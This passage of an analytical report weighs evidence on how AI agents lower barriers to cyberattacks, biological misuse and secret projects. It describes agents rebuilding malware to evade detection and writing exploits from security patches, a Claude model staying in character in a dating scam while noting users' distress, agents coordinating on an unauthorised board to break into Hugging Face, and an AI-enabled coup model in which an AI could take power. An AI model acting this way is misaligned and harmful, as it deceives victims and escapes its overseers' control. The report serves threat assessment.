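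Guru and colleagues attribute GTG-1002's score to orchestration, the way its scaffold linked the techniques into an attack that agents could carry out. If two attackers used the same 30 techniques, one with a chatbot and the other by spending a few minutes approving agents' plans, their ATT&CK entries would be identical. But the attacker with agents would need much less time and could attack more targets at once.

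ATT&CK has no entries for agents that choose the next step or carry out a whole attack chain, and Guru and colleagues want it to add some. Their explanation for GTG-1002's score is plausible, but it rests on one case. Anthropic had also publicly described the campaign as a landmark before its staff published the score.

If orchestration does matter most, GTG-1002's advantage may not last. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that frameworks anyone can download now reproduce much of the group's scaffold. It also reported that every class of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals, has adopted this way of working.

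### Rebuilding tools and stealing data within hours

The methods and targets of one group in that report, GTG-20006, match those of Russian state espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole data from government bodies and drone companies. When security companies learn to recognise a spying tool, the spies usually have to modify or replace it. GTG-20006 gave this job to agents, which checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, changed and rebuilt it until it was no longer detected.

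The main saving was in programmers' time. Detection also cost the attackers less. In the earlier invented example, a 1% chance of losing $10,000 to detection raised the cost per success from $50 to $1,050. If agents could rebuild the tool, reducing the loss to $100, each success would cost $60.

People still refined the instructions that controlled the agents' workflows, and directed some of the intrusions. Anthropic doesn't say how often the agents rebuilt a tool successfully or how long it took. It says capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past traditional detection faster than defenders can update it.

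Anthropic's GTG-50014 covers suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. In one case, they began stealing data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. In another, they used a developer's stolen access token, a digital key, to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. An affiliate that broke into a software provider took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, covering over 40 companies' systems, in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work.

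The affiliates seem to have saved time and needed less knowledge of each victim's systems. They often gave an agent a general goal and let it work out how an unfamiliar network was organised. Some saved money by running their agents on AI keys stolen from victims. People still chose the goals and made the extortion demands. The size of the saving is unknown, because ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts and Anthropic gives no times for comparable thefts without AI.

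### How much skill do attackers still need?

Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Its evidence better supports the claim that attackers can work in smaller groups than the claim that they need less skill. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group, used agents to search for unknown flaws in network equipment, and the agents produced more than a dozen possible findings in a month. Two of the group's members were undergraduates, but they weren't novices, since they were studying computing and one had interned at a security company.

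The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) similarly says that ARTEX, an open-source agent framework, lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks*, 2026). This is useful support from outside the AI industry, though the statement doesn't describe any particular attacker or compare attacks with and without ARTEX.

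Skill may still matter most in long attacks on carefully chosen targets. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, says well-resourced state hackers keep an advantage in such attacks, though he thinks AI is lowering the barriers for ordinary criminals (Information Age, *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*).

An attacker's goals also affect how much work they are willing to delegate to agents. Google's *the evolving role of the red team* argues that criminals who attack many organisations can accept an agent's mistakes, while attackers with particular targets hesitate because a mistake could make them lose access that was hard to get. GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 were spying on particular targets and still delegated, but they seem to have done so most where a mistake would harm them least. GTG-1002 kept human approval for the riskiest steps, and GTG-20006's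 agents could test a rebuilt tool before anyone used it on a victim.

### Google's changing view of autonomous attacks

Google's threat analysts publish a regular report on how attackers use AI. In February 2026, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described "productivity gains" in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. After that report but before May, Google vice president Sandra Joyce said that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale had not yet been widely seen, according to *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026). By May, Google was describing industrial-scale use of AI models.

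Google's September edition still reported no "fully autonomous pipelines" in attacks on real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*. But it described an attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used agents to steal thousands of other people's login details. Planning, building and running the operation took less than six hours. The agents searched for weaknesses and fixed problems without manual help. Google therefore doesn't seem to count an attack as fully autonomous when agents run only part of it alone.

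Google's next edition, published on 16 November and subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, reported the first case its analysts had seen of attackers automating both the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, with no human involved. The evidence came from an exposed server running a framework called exploit_agent. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) says the framework examines security updates to popular web applications, infers which flaw each one fixes, then writes and launches an attack. It can reach systems whose owners haven't yet installed the update.

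The server also held stolen data and scripts for later stages of an attack. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not say how many organisations were affected or establish that the stolen data came from an attack written by exploit_agent. Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee told Information Age that the attacker had used AI to automate the process up to and including unauthorised access to organisations, which is a more definite claim than the published evidence supports.

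Even if she is right, exploit_agent automated only part of an attack chain. Someone had to install it and supply the keys to the AI models. The operator also seems to have been particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. OhmyNews' *먹지도 자지도 않는 해커, 혼자 취약점 찾아 공격하는 AI* reports that Google's scale puts the current threat at stage 5, where AI carries out several steps of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months. The title of Google's announcement, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, therefore goes further than the evidence supports, unless "autonomous" includes partly automated attacks.

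exploit_agent probably helps attackers mainly by shortening the time between the release of a security update and a working attack. This type of attack suits AI because the search is narrow. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* explains that a model can concentrate on a few sources, such as the changed code and the notes published with it, whereas finding an unknown flaw requires a broader search. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says most attackers still use known weaknesses, but faster and on a larger scale.

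In an August attack on the print management software PaperCut, the attacker used AI to write attack code and compile a list of targets within four days of the disclosure of two flaws, according to findings by the security company GreyNoise that OhmyNews cites. The attacker targeted hundreds of organisations. Another security company, Huntress, used AI to write its own attack code within a day of the disclosure. Organisations therefore now have little time to install an update, although these cases don't show how long the work would have taken without AI.

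### An agent captured by a decoy

In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec captured an attacker's full instructions to an AI agent by setting up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Symantec described the instructions on 21 October. The agent was to find targets, break in, steal login details, install software that generates cryptocurrency for the attacker, and reinfect systems that had been cleaned. It had about 74 tools and permission to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval.

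The decoy did not run the attacker's tools, so Symantec saw what the agent was supposed to do but not whether it could do it. For example, the agent was allowed up to 100,000 actions, but Symantec could not tell how many would succeed. Symantec considers none of the techniques new, but thinks that combining them in one agent reduces the skill another attacker would need. The plan requires little from a person beyond a goal. The agent would also save the attacker money by running on AI services that other people pay for.

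This saving can be large. According to Help Net Security, fraudulent charges reached $1 million in the worst cases of stolen AI access that Google's Mandiant unit investigated in 2026. High prices may therefore do little to deter someone who can steal access to a model.

### Selection, baselines and interests

AI developers can monitor only the use of their own models. Anthropic can study misuse of Claude in detail, but it can't see what the same attacker does with another company's model or with an open-weight model on private hardware. If attackers move to open-weight models to avoid bans, a developer could record less misuse while total misuse rises. Google also investigates break-ins at other organisations, which gives it a wider view, but investigators can't always tell whether an attacker used AI.

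The known cases also overrepresent attackers who are easy to catch. Analysts found exploit_agent and the Cairn panels in the NorForge case because their operators had left them exposed to the internet. Google says current attack frameworks sacrifice stealth for speed and leave recognisable traces. More careful attackers could be using agents without appearing in these reports.

Companies then choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic's September report covers only the most notable ones. If Anthropic found 1,000 misuse cases, of which 990 involved routine help with code and ten involved agents running attacks, a report on only those ten could leave readers thinking that agents run most AI-assisted attacks. The study of 832 accounts is less selective, and its finding that 6.5% used Claude for lateral movement is probably a better guide to typical misuse than GTG-1002 is.

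None of these reports includes a measured baseline. Anthropic says that campaigns like those in its September report would have required many skilled operators a year earlier, but this is the company's own judgement. Even in a very serious attack, AI may have added little to what a capable state group could already do.

The companies also have an interest in how readers see these attacks. Google's announcement about autonomous attacks promotes its own AI security product. Anthropic ends its GTG-1002 report by arguing that the abilities attackers misused also make Claude crucial for defence. Such interests could lead a company to exaggerate the threat. But a developer might also play down misuse of its own model, because misuse reflects badly on its safeguards, so it isn't obvious which way any bias runs.

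Press coverage often adds little independent evidence. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, for example, relies on Anthropic for its account of the attacks. The NorForge case has more independent support because some victims confirmed incidents to Reuters.

Security companies could estimate uplift more directly by comparing the same group's break-ins with and without agents. They would need to match attacks by type of target and record the time from first access to data theft, the number of people involved and the share of attempts that succeeded. They would also need to include failed attacks, which victims may never notice. To learn how common agent-led attacks are, developers could have outside researchers review a random sample of banned accounts alongside the striking cases they already publish.

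## Do agents lower the barriers to biological harm?

Biology is a test of how far an agent's abilities extend to the physical world, because only part of the work is digital. An agent could take over reading the scientific literature, designing DNA, planning experiments and analysing results, but growing cells, handling liquids and obtaining materials require manual work, premises and money.

Some of the physical work also depends on tacit skill, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. For example, an experienced biologist may see at a glance that cells look unhealthy but be unable to explain how they can tell.

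In an invented example, a project succeeds only if both its digital and physical parts succeed. Each actor has a 10% chance of completing the digital part without an agent and a 100% chance with one.

| Actor | Chance of completing the physical part | Overall chance without an agent | Overall chance with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with no laboratory | 5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Trained team with a laboratory | 80% | 8% | 80% |

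The agent makes both actors ten times as likely to succeed, but the novice's chance rises only from 0.5% to 5%, while the team's rises from 8% to 80%. Further improvements in agents' digital work would not raise the novice's chance above 5% unless something also helped with the physical work.

### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial with 153 participants, is the largest published test of whether AI helps with physical work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, people with little or no experience of laboratory biology attended up to 39 four-hour sessions at a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous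 requests. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Together these modelled making a virus from its genetic code. The researchers made assumptions about the completion rate when they planned the trial, and a separate survey asked subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict it.

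| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

The 95% confidence interval is wide because there were so few successes. It ranges from AI cutting the chance of success by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

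The researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% probability that AI helped at all. For the whole core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 times, which would raise the internet group's 6.6% completion rate to about 8.7%. This is weaker evidence than the planned comparison because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people finished.

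AI seems to have helped people get further even when they didn't finish a task. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

The clearest gain was in growing cells. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

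The internet group's 55.3% is also surprising, since the researchers had expected this task to be hard because people usually learn it by working alongside someone experienced. The need for tacit skill evidently doesn't always stop a novice who has time to practise, and some of that skill can be learned from video. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, had results more favorable to AI but only ten participants. The participants, employees with no laboratory experience, tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein, a routine procedure that takes about three days. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model finished, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a lead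 at least that large for the AI group would still occur by chance about 26% of the time.

Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the pilot doesn't show what participants could have done alone. The results of the second attempts are unclear because the researchers report that one more person in the internet group succeeded, which would make two of five, but give the total as three.

When the pilot's researchers tried an earlier version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, it often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The version used in the study didn't seem to have this problem, but some participants found its answers so long that reading them slowed their work.

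The Los Alamos researchers recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, since a task that most people can complete leaves little room for improvement. But as the 153-person trial shows, researchers learn little about how much AI helped if almost nobody can complete the task with it either.

AISI reports more positive results from its own laboratory studies. It says novices succeeded at hard tasks with a model's help, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But AISI gives no success rates, and more motivated people might both use the model more and work harder at the bench. In the 153-person trial, heavier users of AI weren't significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. AISI also reported the 4.7-fold improvement in non-experts' odds of writing a feasible protocol, which is better supported, with an interval of 2.8 to 7.9.

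### Why did novices gain more at a computer?

Zhang and colleagues found a much clearer benefit when the task was digital. Across eight sets of biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. Their summary says that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is the ratio of the odds of a correct answer (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

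Participants in both studies used mostly the same generation of models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain why AI helped more on the digital tasks than in the laboratory. The laboratory trial's small number of successes probably isn't the whole explanation either. The upper end of its interval for a typical task is a 2.62-fold increase, below the 3.4-fold rise in accuracy on the digital tasks, though the two studies measured success differently.

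A more likely reason is that a model can produce the entire answer to a digital task, and a novice can submit it without understanding it. In a laboratory, the novice still has to carry out the model's instructions, which means finding the right equipment, working cleanly and recognising when something has gone wrong. Feedback is also slower. A faulty program can fail within seconds and produce an error message, whereas a failed experiment may take days and leave no clue to the cause.

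Access to information may also explain some of the difference. AI failed to help on only one of the eight sets of tasks, a design challenge on which novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for this challenge, so AI's ability to find information was less useful. But this explanation is uncertain, because the researchers had also left out part of the instructions by mistake and the models refused some requests.

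Novices in both groups were overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it. Confident mistakes matter more in a laboratory than on a test because they can waste materials and several days of work.

### Agents compared with expert biologists

Novices in the laboratory trial had trouble with some of the digital tasks. To assemble DNA, they first had to work out which pieces and chemicals they needed, and the models often got these wrong. The AI group requested its first materials sooner than the internet group but was about equally likely to request the right ones. The AI group used chatbots, whereas an agent with suitable software could test its design on a computer before anyone handled the materials.

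In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models as agents, giving them software tools and three tasks: designing short pieces of DNA that join into a longer one, programming a laboratory robot to join such pieces, and a task related to the safety screening of DNA orders. For comparison, they gave biologists up to five hours for each task, without AI. The biologists had a doctorate or equivalent experience, and at least two years of programming experience.

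| Task | Experts' average score | Agents' average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Designing pieces of DNA | 33% | 70–100% |
| Programming the robot | 20% | 51–100% |

With refusals excluded, every model scored higher than the median expert on every task. The agents were weakest on the screening task, which has no published method and requires original reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude that models can apply established biology at an expert level but are less able to solve new problems.

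These scores measure what the models can do, not what an ordinary user would get from them. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, refused more than half of the requests to design DNA but still scored 100%, because refusals don't count towards the score.

The comparison also understates the experts' ability. Only 9 to 13 experts attempted each task, and they had to write code for design work that biologists normally do with dedicated software or by hand. Some lost marks for programming errors rather than mistakes in biology. An agent that beats them on this test may therefore have a smaller advantage over experts using their usual tools.

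Zhang and colleagues gave the DNA design task to novices who could program. Those with AI scored 78%, compared with 17% for those without it. Experts averaged 33% in the study by Liu and colleagues, well below the novices with AI, but the two groups worked under different conditions.

Liu and colleagues tested whether success in simulation carries over to the laboratory by having OpenAI's o4-mini write programs for a real robot. A human assistant sent the model photographs of the robot's work area, told it where the materials were and ran its programs. If a program failed to load, the assistant sent back the error, and the model consistently fixed the problem on its next try. All three attempts to assemble DNA succeeded.

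The model did better with the real robot than in simulation, probably because in simulation it didn't always check its work. The assistant needed no expertise to pass on error messages, so this part of the job would be easy to automate or give to a novice. But people still had to set up the robot, supply the materials and test the finished DNA. The experiment also covered only one step of a much longer process.

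No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 agents. The 153-person trial tested novices using 2025 chatbots, and the robot experiment did not measure how much its model would help a novice, so neither shows whether today's agents would raise the 5% completion rate.

### From helping novices to extending experts

In an article for GovAI, a research organisation, Righetti and colleagues argue that coding agents are blurring a distinction that biosecurity researchers have relied on. In the older view, chatbots "raise the floor" by helping novices do what trained people can already do, while specialised biological models "raise the ceiling" by helping experts do new things. The best known of these models, AlphaFold, predicts the structure of proteins.

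A coding agent can operate specialised biological models itself. A novice who couldn't have installed one can ask the agent to run it, and an expert can have the agent generate and compare many more designs than before. Righetti and colleagues add that agents could help people modify these models or build new ones, so a single agent could expand what both novices and experts are able to do.

Their weekend experiment, in which a restart wiped the coding agent's memory, offers some support. The researcher, an AI engineer with no background in biology, was using the agent to partly undo a safety measure in an open-weight model of DNA. A biologist had previously needed several weeks for similar work, though some of the difference came from code that other researchers had published in the meantime. Because the researcher had experience with AI, the experiment also provides little evidence about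 what someone who knows neither biology nor AI could do.

The altered model got better at predicting the data used to retrain it, but its improvement on new data wasn't statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues think the model poses little risk because better ones are already public, but they see the experiment as a warning about safety measures that depend on programming being difficult.

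Even if programming becomes easy, a lack of data could limit what agents can build. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 with 2026 hardware. Scientists had spent decades and about $12 billion collecting the data it learned from. An agent could make training cheaper, but it couldn't produce such data without a laboratory.

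How much this limits misuse depends on whether the necessary data already exist. Someone building a model like AlphaFold today could use its public training data without spending the $12 billion, but cost would be an obstacle for a model that needed measurements nobody had made. Righetti and colleagues think data may be a strong bottleneck, but they are uncertain, partly because agents could gather information scattered across published papers.

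Experts are also limited by how many designs they can test in a laboratory. If an agent produces 10,000 designs and a laboratory can test 100 a year, the extra designs are useful only if the agent ranks a good one among the first 100. A specialised model could therefore be very valuable to an expert if its predictions are accurate, but otherwise it would mostly add designs that go untested.

### Can automation replace the physical work?

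Even with a good design, an actor has to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and test the result. The 153-person trial made these steps easier than they would be in reality. Participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, and they didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project. Someone starting with nothing would also have to order new materials after failed experiments, and each order gives suppliers another chance to become suspicious.

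In other ways the trial was harder than a real attempt. Participants had at most 156 hours, and they weren't allowed to study at home or ask other people for help. A determined group could work for much longer and share what it learned. The trial's completion rates are therefore a poor estimate of what such a group could achieve, and could be too high or too low.

Automation could remove some physical obstacles. The robot in Liu and colleagues' experiment did work that would otherwise take a steady hand and some practice. Righetti and colleagues point to early cases in which AI planned experiments and people carried them out, and think machines may eventually do the physical work too. An actor could also pay an outside company to do the work, or use a cloud laboratory, which carries out experiments for remote customers. The provider's staff and machines would then supply the tacit skill the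 actor lacked.

But automation and outsourcing don't remove the need for money, materials or other people's cooperation. Someone has to buy a robot, set it up and keep it supplied. An outside company can ask who its customer is and what an experiment is for, and can refuse the work. Righetti and colleagues therefore want governments to require screening of DNA orders and to oversee cloud laboratories. They expect agents to have more trouble getting past these checks than past safety measures that exist only in software.

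The effect of automation on misuse thus depends partly on how well companies carry out such checks. If the checks are poor, an actor could replace years of training with a series of orders. But outsourcing requires deceiving more outsiders than doing all the work in a private laboratory, so good checks could make a harmful project easier to discover. The published robot experiment doesn't settle this, because the people who ran it already had access to a laboratory.

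### Biological cases in Anthropic's misuse report

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant to cause harm, because the same research could lead to a vaccine or a treatment.

The first case involved a grant application for gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. The researchers wanted to make a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system, and they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic's filters blocked the original requests. The company later found Claude helping to edit the group's research documents, and it infers from this that the work had gone beyond a proposal.

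In the second case, a scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning research on how an animal virus adapts to mammals. Claude helped design the study, analyse data and decide which experiments to do first. Anthropic's filters limited the scientist to its weakest models, and the research seemed to be at a very early stage.

The third case was another grant application, about a virus's ability to evade the immune system. Claude Opus 5 drafted all of it in about an hour. The last two cases involved computer-based work on toxins. One scientist built software to optimise molecules found in venom. The other redesigned toxins for a national programme and asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

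Outside reviewers who read the report before its release were more alarmed than Anthropic. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times article, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense responsible for biological defence programmes, who called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Anthropic's evidence doesn't establish this. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company didn't know whether the military institute's research "was meant to be weaponised".

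The five cases are good evidence that scientists want AI's help with potentially dangerous research, but no evidence that novices can now do such research. The scientists were more like the trained team in the invented example than the novice in it, since they already had expertise and, in at least some cases, an institution behind them. Claude helped with planning, analysis, writing and software, the parts of research that are easiest to delegate.

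It is much harder to tell how far this help advanced the research. A trained virologist could have written a grant application without AI, and saving a few weeks on paperwork may make little difference to a project that takes years. Help with choosing and interpreting experiments could matter more, because it might save a laboratory months of work on the wrong ones. Anthropic doesn't estimate the time saved in either case.

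Anthropic says its 2025 models were far from able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It can no longer give that assurance about its newest models, which it has released with stricter limits on biological questions. Laboratory trials could help show how much these models aid trained scientists, but the published trials have tested only novices.

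## Can agents replace the people a harmful project needs?

At least some of the scientists in Anthropic's biological cases had the backing of an institution, which supplied colleagues as well as equipment. Someone planning a crime usually has to find his own helpers. People are one of the four resources an actor needs, along with money, time and skill. Besides paying them, the organiser has to approach them without alerting the wrong person, explain the work, check it, and trust them for as long as the secret matters. Any of them may refuse, fail, talk or get caught.

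### What each helper adds to the risk

Suppose a plan needs n helpers, and each has the same independent chance q of exposing or abandoning it. The plan survives if none of them does, which has probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 10%, an invented figure, the plan's chance of survival is 48% with seven helpers and 90% with one. An agent that replaced six of the seven would almost double that chance, even if it did their work no better.

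Research on secrecy suggests that 10% is far too high for leaks alone. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled how long conspiracies of different sizes could last, to test claims such as that the moon landings were faked. If each of N participants has a chance p of leaking in a year, the group leaks at a rate of φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N a year, and the chance that the secret has come out after t years is 1 − e^(−φt).

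Grimes estimated p from three scandals, which were the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests, and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. His estimates range from about 4 in a million per person per year for PRISM to about 250 in a million for the FBI case. The table applies the FBI rate to a project that lasts one year.

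| People who know | Chance the plan holds, at the illustrative 10% each | Chance the secret holds for a year, at Grimes's highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99.98% |
| 7 | 48% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 98% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 80% |

Grimes deliberately kept his rates low to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. For PRISM, he counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff, though far fewer probably knew about the programme. For the FBI, he counted 500 forensic staff, though only 28 analysts did the discredited hair comparisons. If those 28 were the only ones who knew, the rate would be about 0.4% per person per year, and seven people would have about a 3% chance of exposure in a year. His model also leaves out helpers who quit and discovery by outsiders, both of which the 10% includes.

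The data could also make people look more likely to leak than they are, because Grimes could study only secrets that came out. Government employees with careers to protect are a poor guide to hired criminals, who may inform on each other for a shorter sentence. Still, none of this evidence supports a figure as high as 10%. For a group of seven, an agent may help more by reducing the need to recruit, instruct and pay people than by reducing the risk of a leak.

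Secrecy is much harder to maintain in projects that need hundreds or thousands of people. At Grimes's highest leak rate, a secret shared by 1,000 people has about a 66% chance of coming out within five years, compared with about 1% for a secret shared by ten.

Agents can also reduce the risk of exposure by finishing sooner. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* sets out the general form of Grimes's model, which covers groups whose size changes and adds up the risk over time. For a small group, the total risk is roughly proportional to the number of person-years of involvement. Replacing seven people working for a year with one person working for two months cuts involvement from seven person-years to a sixth of one, and so cuts the risk about 42-fold. But helpers who leave still know the secret, so an actor gains more by never recruiting someone than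 by dismissing them early.

### When a ruler no longer needs people

Seizing or keeping control of a country has always taken many people. A ruler needs soldiers who follow orders and officials who keep working, and he can fall if enough of them refuse. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this dependence on human cooperation, so that a small group could seize power. In the model above, n would fall from many thousands to a handful.

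A commenter on the article points out that the plotters would have to trust the AI instead. They couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time, so an AI system with its own aims might easily take power for itself. Anyone who replaces helpers with agents has to trust the agents instead to some extent, though a fraudster risks much less by doing so than a dictator does.

The independence assumption also fits agents badly. Soldiers can refuse individually, but many copies of one model may all obey an order or all refuse it. If there is a 10% chance that all the copies refuse, and otherwise they all obey, a plan that needs 1,000 copies to obey has a 90% chance of going ahead. A plan that needs 1,000 people to obey would almost certainly fail if each had an independent 10% chance of refusing.

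### Surveillance, propaganda and scams with fewer staff

Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, but there is evidence that AI already does the work of staff in smaller projects. The clearest cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involve work that used to require many people.

A single consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to do the engineering for a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform, Lakana 360, monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three Malian mobile networks. Malian law requires a court order for some of the records involved, but at the consultant's request, the component that writes a dossier on any phone number runs without one. If he had hired engineers instead, several people would have had the chance to object or tell a journalist.

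A unit in China that gathers intelligence on religious groups once had many teams of analysts. It is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Anthropic doesn't say how good these investigations are, so the remaining staff may be producing more reports without learning more.

In another operation, which seems to have served Chinese state security, an operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to write to people in Syria in the local dialect and to translate their replies as they arrived. Claude did the work of a translator and of specialist staff, but informants were harder to replace. The operator was trying to recruit people with access to Uyghur military units, and each of them could refuse or expose the operation.

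Influence operations show a similar limit, since AI can cheaply replace writers but doesn't supply an audience. A French advertising agency used Claude to run about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Few real people seem to have read them. That may be partly because Anthropic shut down the agency's account early, but most of the influence operations Anthropic found had little or no genuine engagement. The largest audiences came through state broadcasters, which already had listeners and human editors.

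AI can also make human helpers easier to manage. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator ran propaganda through a local radio station. He used Claude to score his staff's articles, recommend whom to dismiss, and write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. He also asked Claude to name real people as militants in order to draw security action against them, but Claude refused.

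Elsewhere, operators stored instructions, approved sources and lists of banned words in files that their agents shared, so people producing material for the same campaign didn't need to coordinate or know each other. A helper who doesn't know the others can expose less of the plan, so this setup improves secrecy even when the number of helpers stays the same.

AI probably saved the most labour in a dating scam. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone on them was human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude sent about 2.36 million messages as more than 4,700 invented people, in conversations with at least 25,000 users. Without AI, sending that many would have taken about 175 people working every day, each sending a message every 30 seconds for eight hours. The studio might have sent fewer messages without AI, though, so this may overstate the number of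 jobs Claude replaced.

The studio still hired people. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to gig workers, who earned money for each message, video call and social media follow. They made the live calls that convinced users the apps were genuine, and a smaller AI model suggested what they should write. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. If the studio had used 175 human employees instead, at least one might have felt sorry for a victim and warned them.

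### Repetitive work on a phone

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, measured how well agents can do the repetitive work behind many scams. The agents operated a real phone by looking at the screen, tapping and typing. Five of them attempted 50 prohibited tasks in commercial apps, including fraud, harassment and review manipulation. A researcher approved every action and blocked the final harmful step, such as sending a message.

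| Model | Tasks completed | Tasks refused | Time per task | Model cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 14% | 320 seconds | $0.215 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6% | 76% | 204 seconds | $0.121 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 78% | 20% | 272 seconds | $0.038 |
| AutoGLM-Phone (open-weight) | 96% | 0% | 89 seconds | Negligible, run locally |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B (open-weight) | 78% | 0% | 58 seconds | Negligible, run locally |

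The researchers took 78 seconds per task doing the same work by hand. GUI-Owl was faster per attempt but failed 22% of the time. If failures took as long as successes, it needed about 75 seconds per success, so it was hardly faster than a person.

Using GUI-Owl would save human labour. A person would need nearly 22 hours to do 1,000 of these tasks. GUI-Owl could do them in about 21 hours on one phone and one consumer graphics card. That assumes it would work as well without a researcher approving each step, and that the app wouldn't block the account, which the study didn't test.

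The tasks were also short. An agent that can post a misleading advert may be unable to run a fraud that lasts for months. For repetitive jobs such as mass reporting, Sun and colleagues counted two repetitions as a success. They defined misuse as anything that broke one of six laws and regulations, so they included tasks such as promoting views against marriage. Many people wouldn't consider that harmful, and a low refusal rate on such tasks is less worrying than one on fraud.

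Even so, the differences in refusals matter for recruitment. An actor can try several models in an afternoon and keep the one that complies, whereas every person he approaches might report him. When Sun and colleagues asked GUI-Owl whether tasks from a larger set were harmful, it correctly labelled 69% of the prohibited ones, but it refused none of the tasks when told to carry them out. Some human helpers would walk away from a job they understood to be harmful.

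### Agents that coordinate with each other

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best evidence so far that agents can organise work among themselves on a large scale. The agents were taking part in an OpenAI evaluation, and no person directed the attack as misuse. METR investigated independently and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack.

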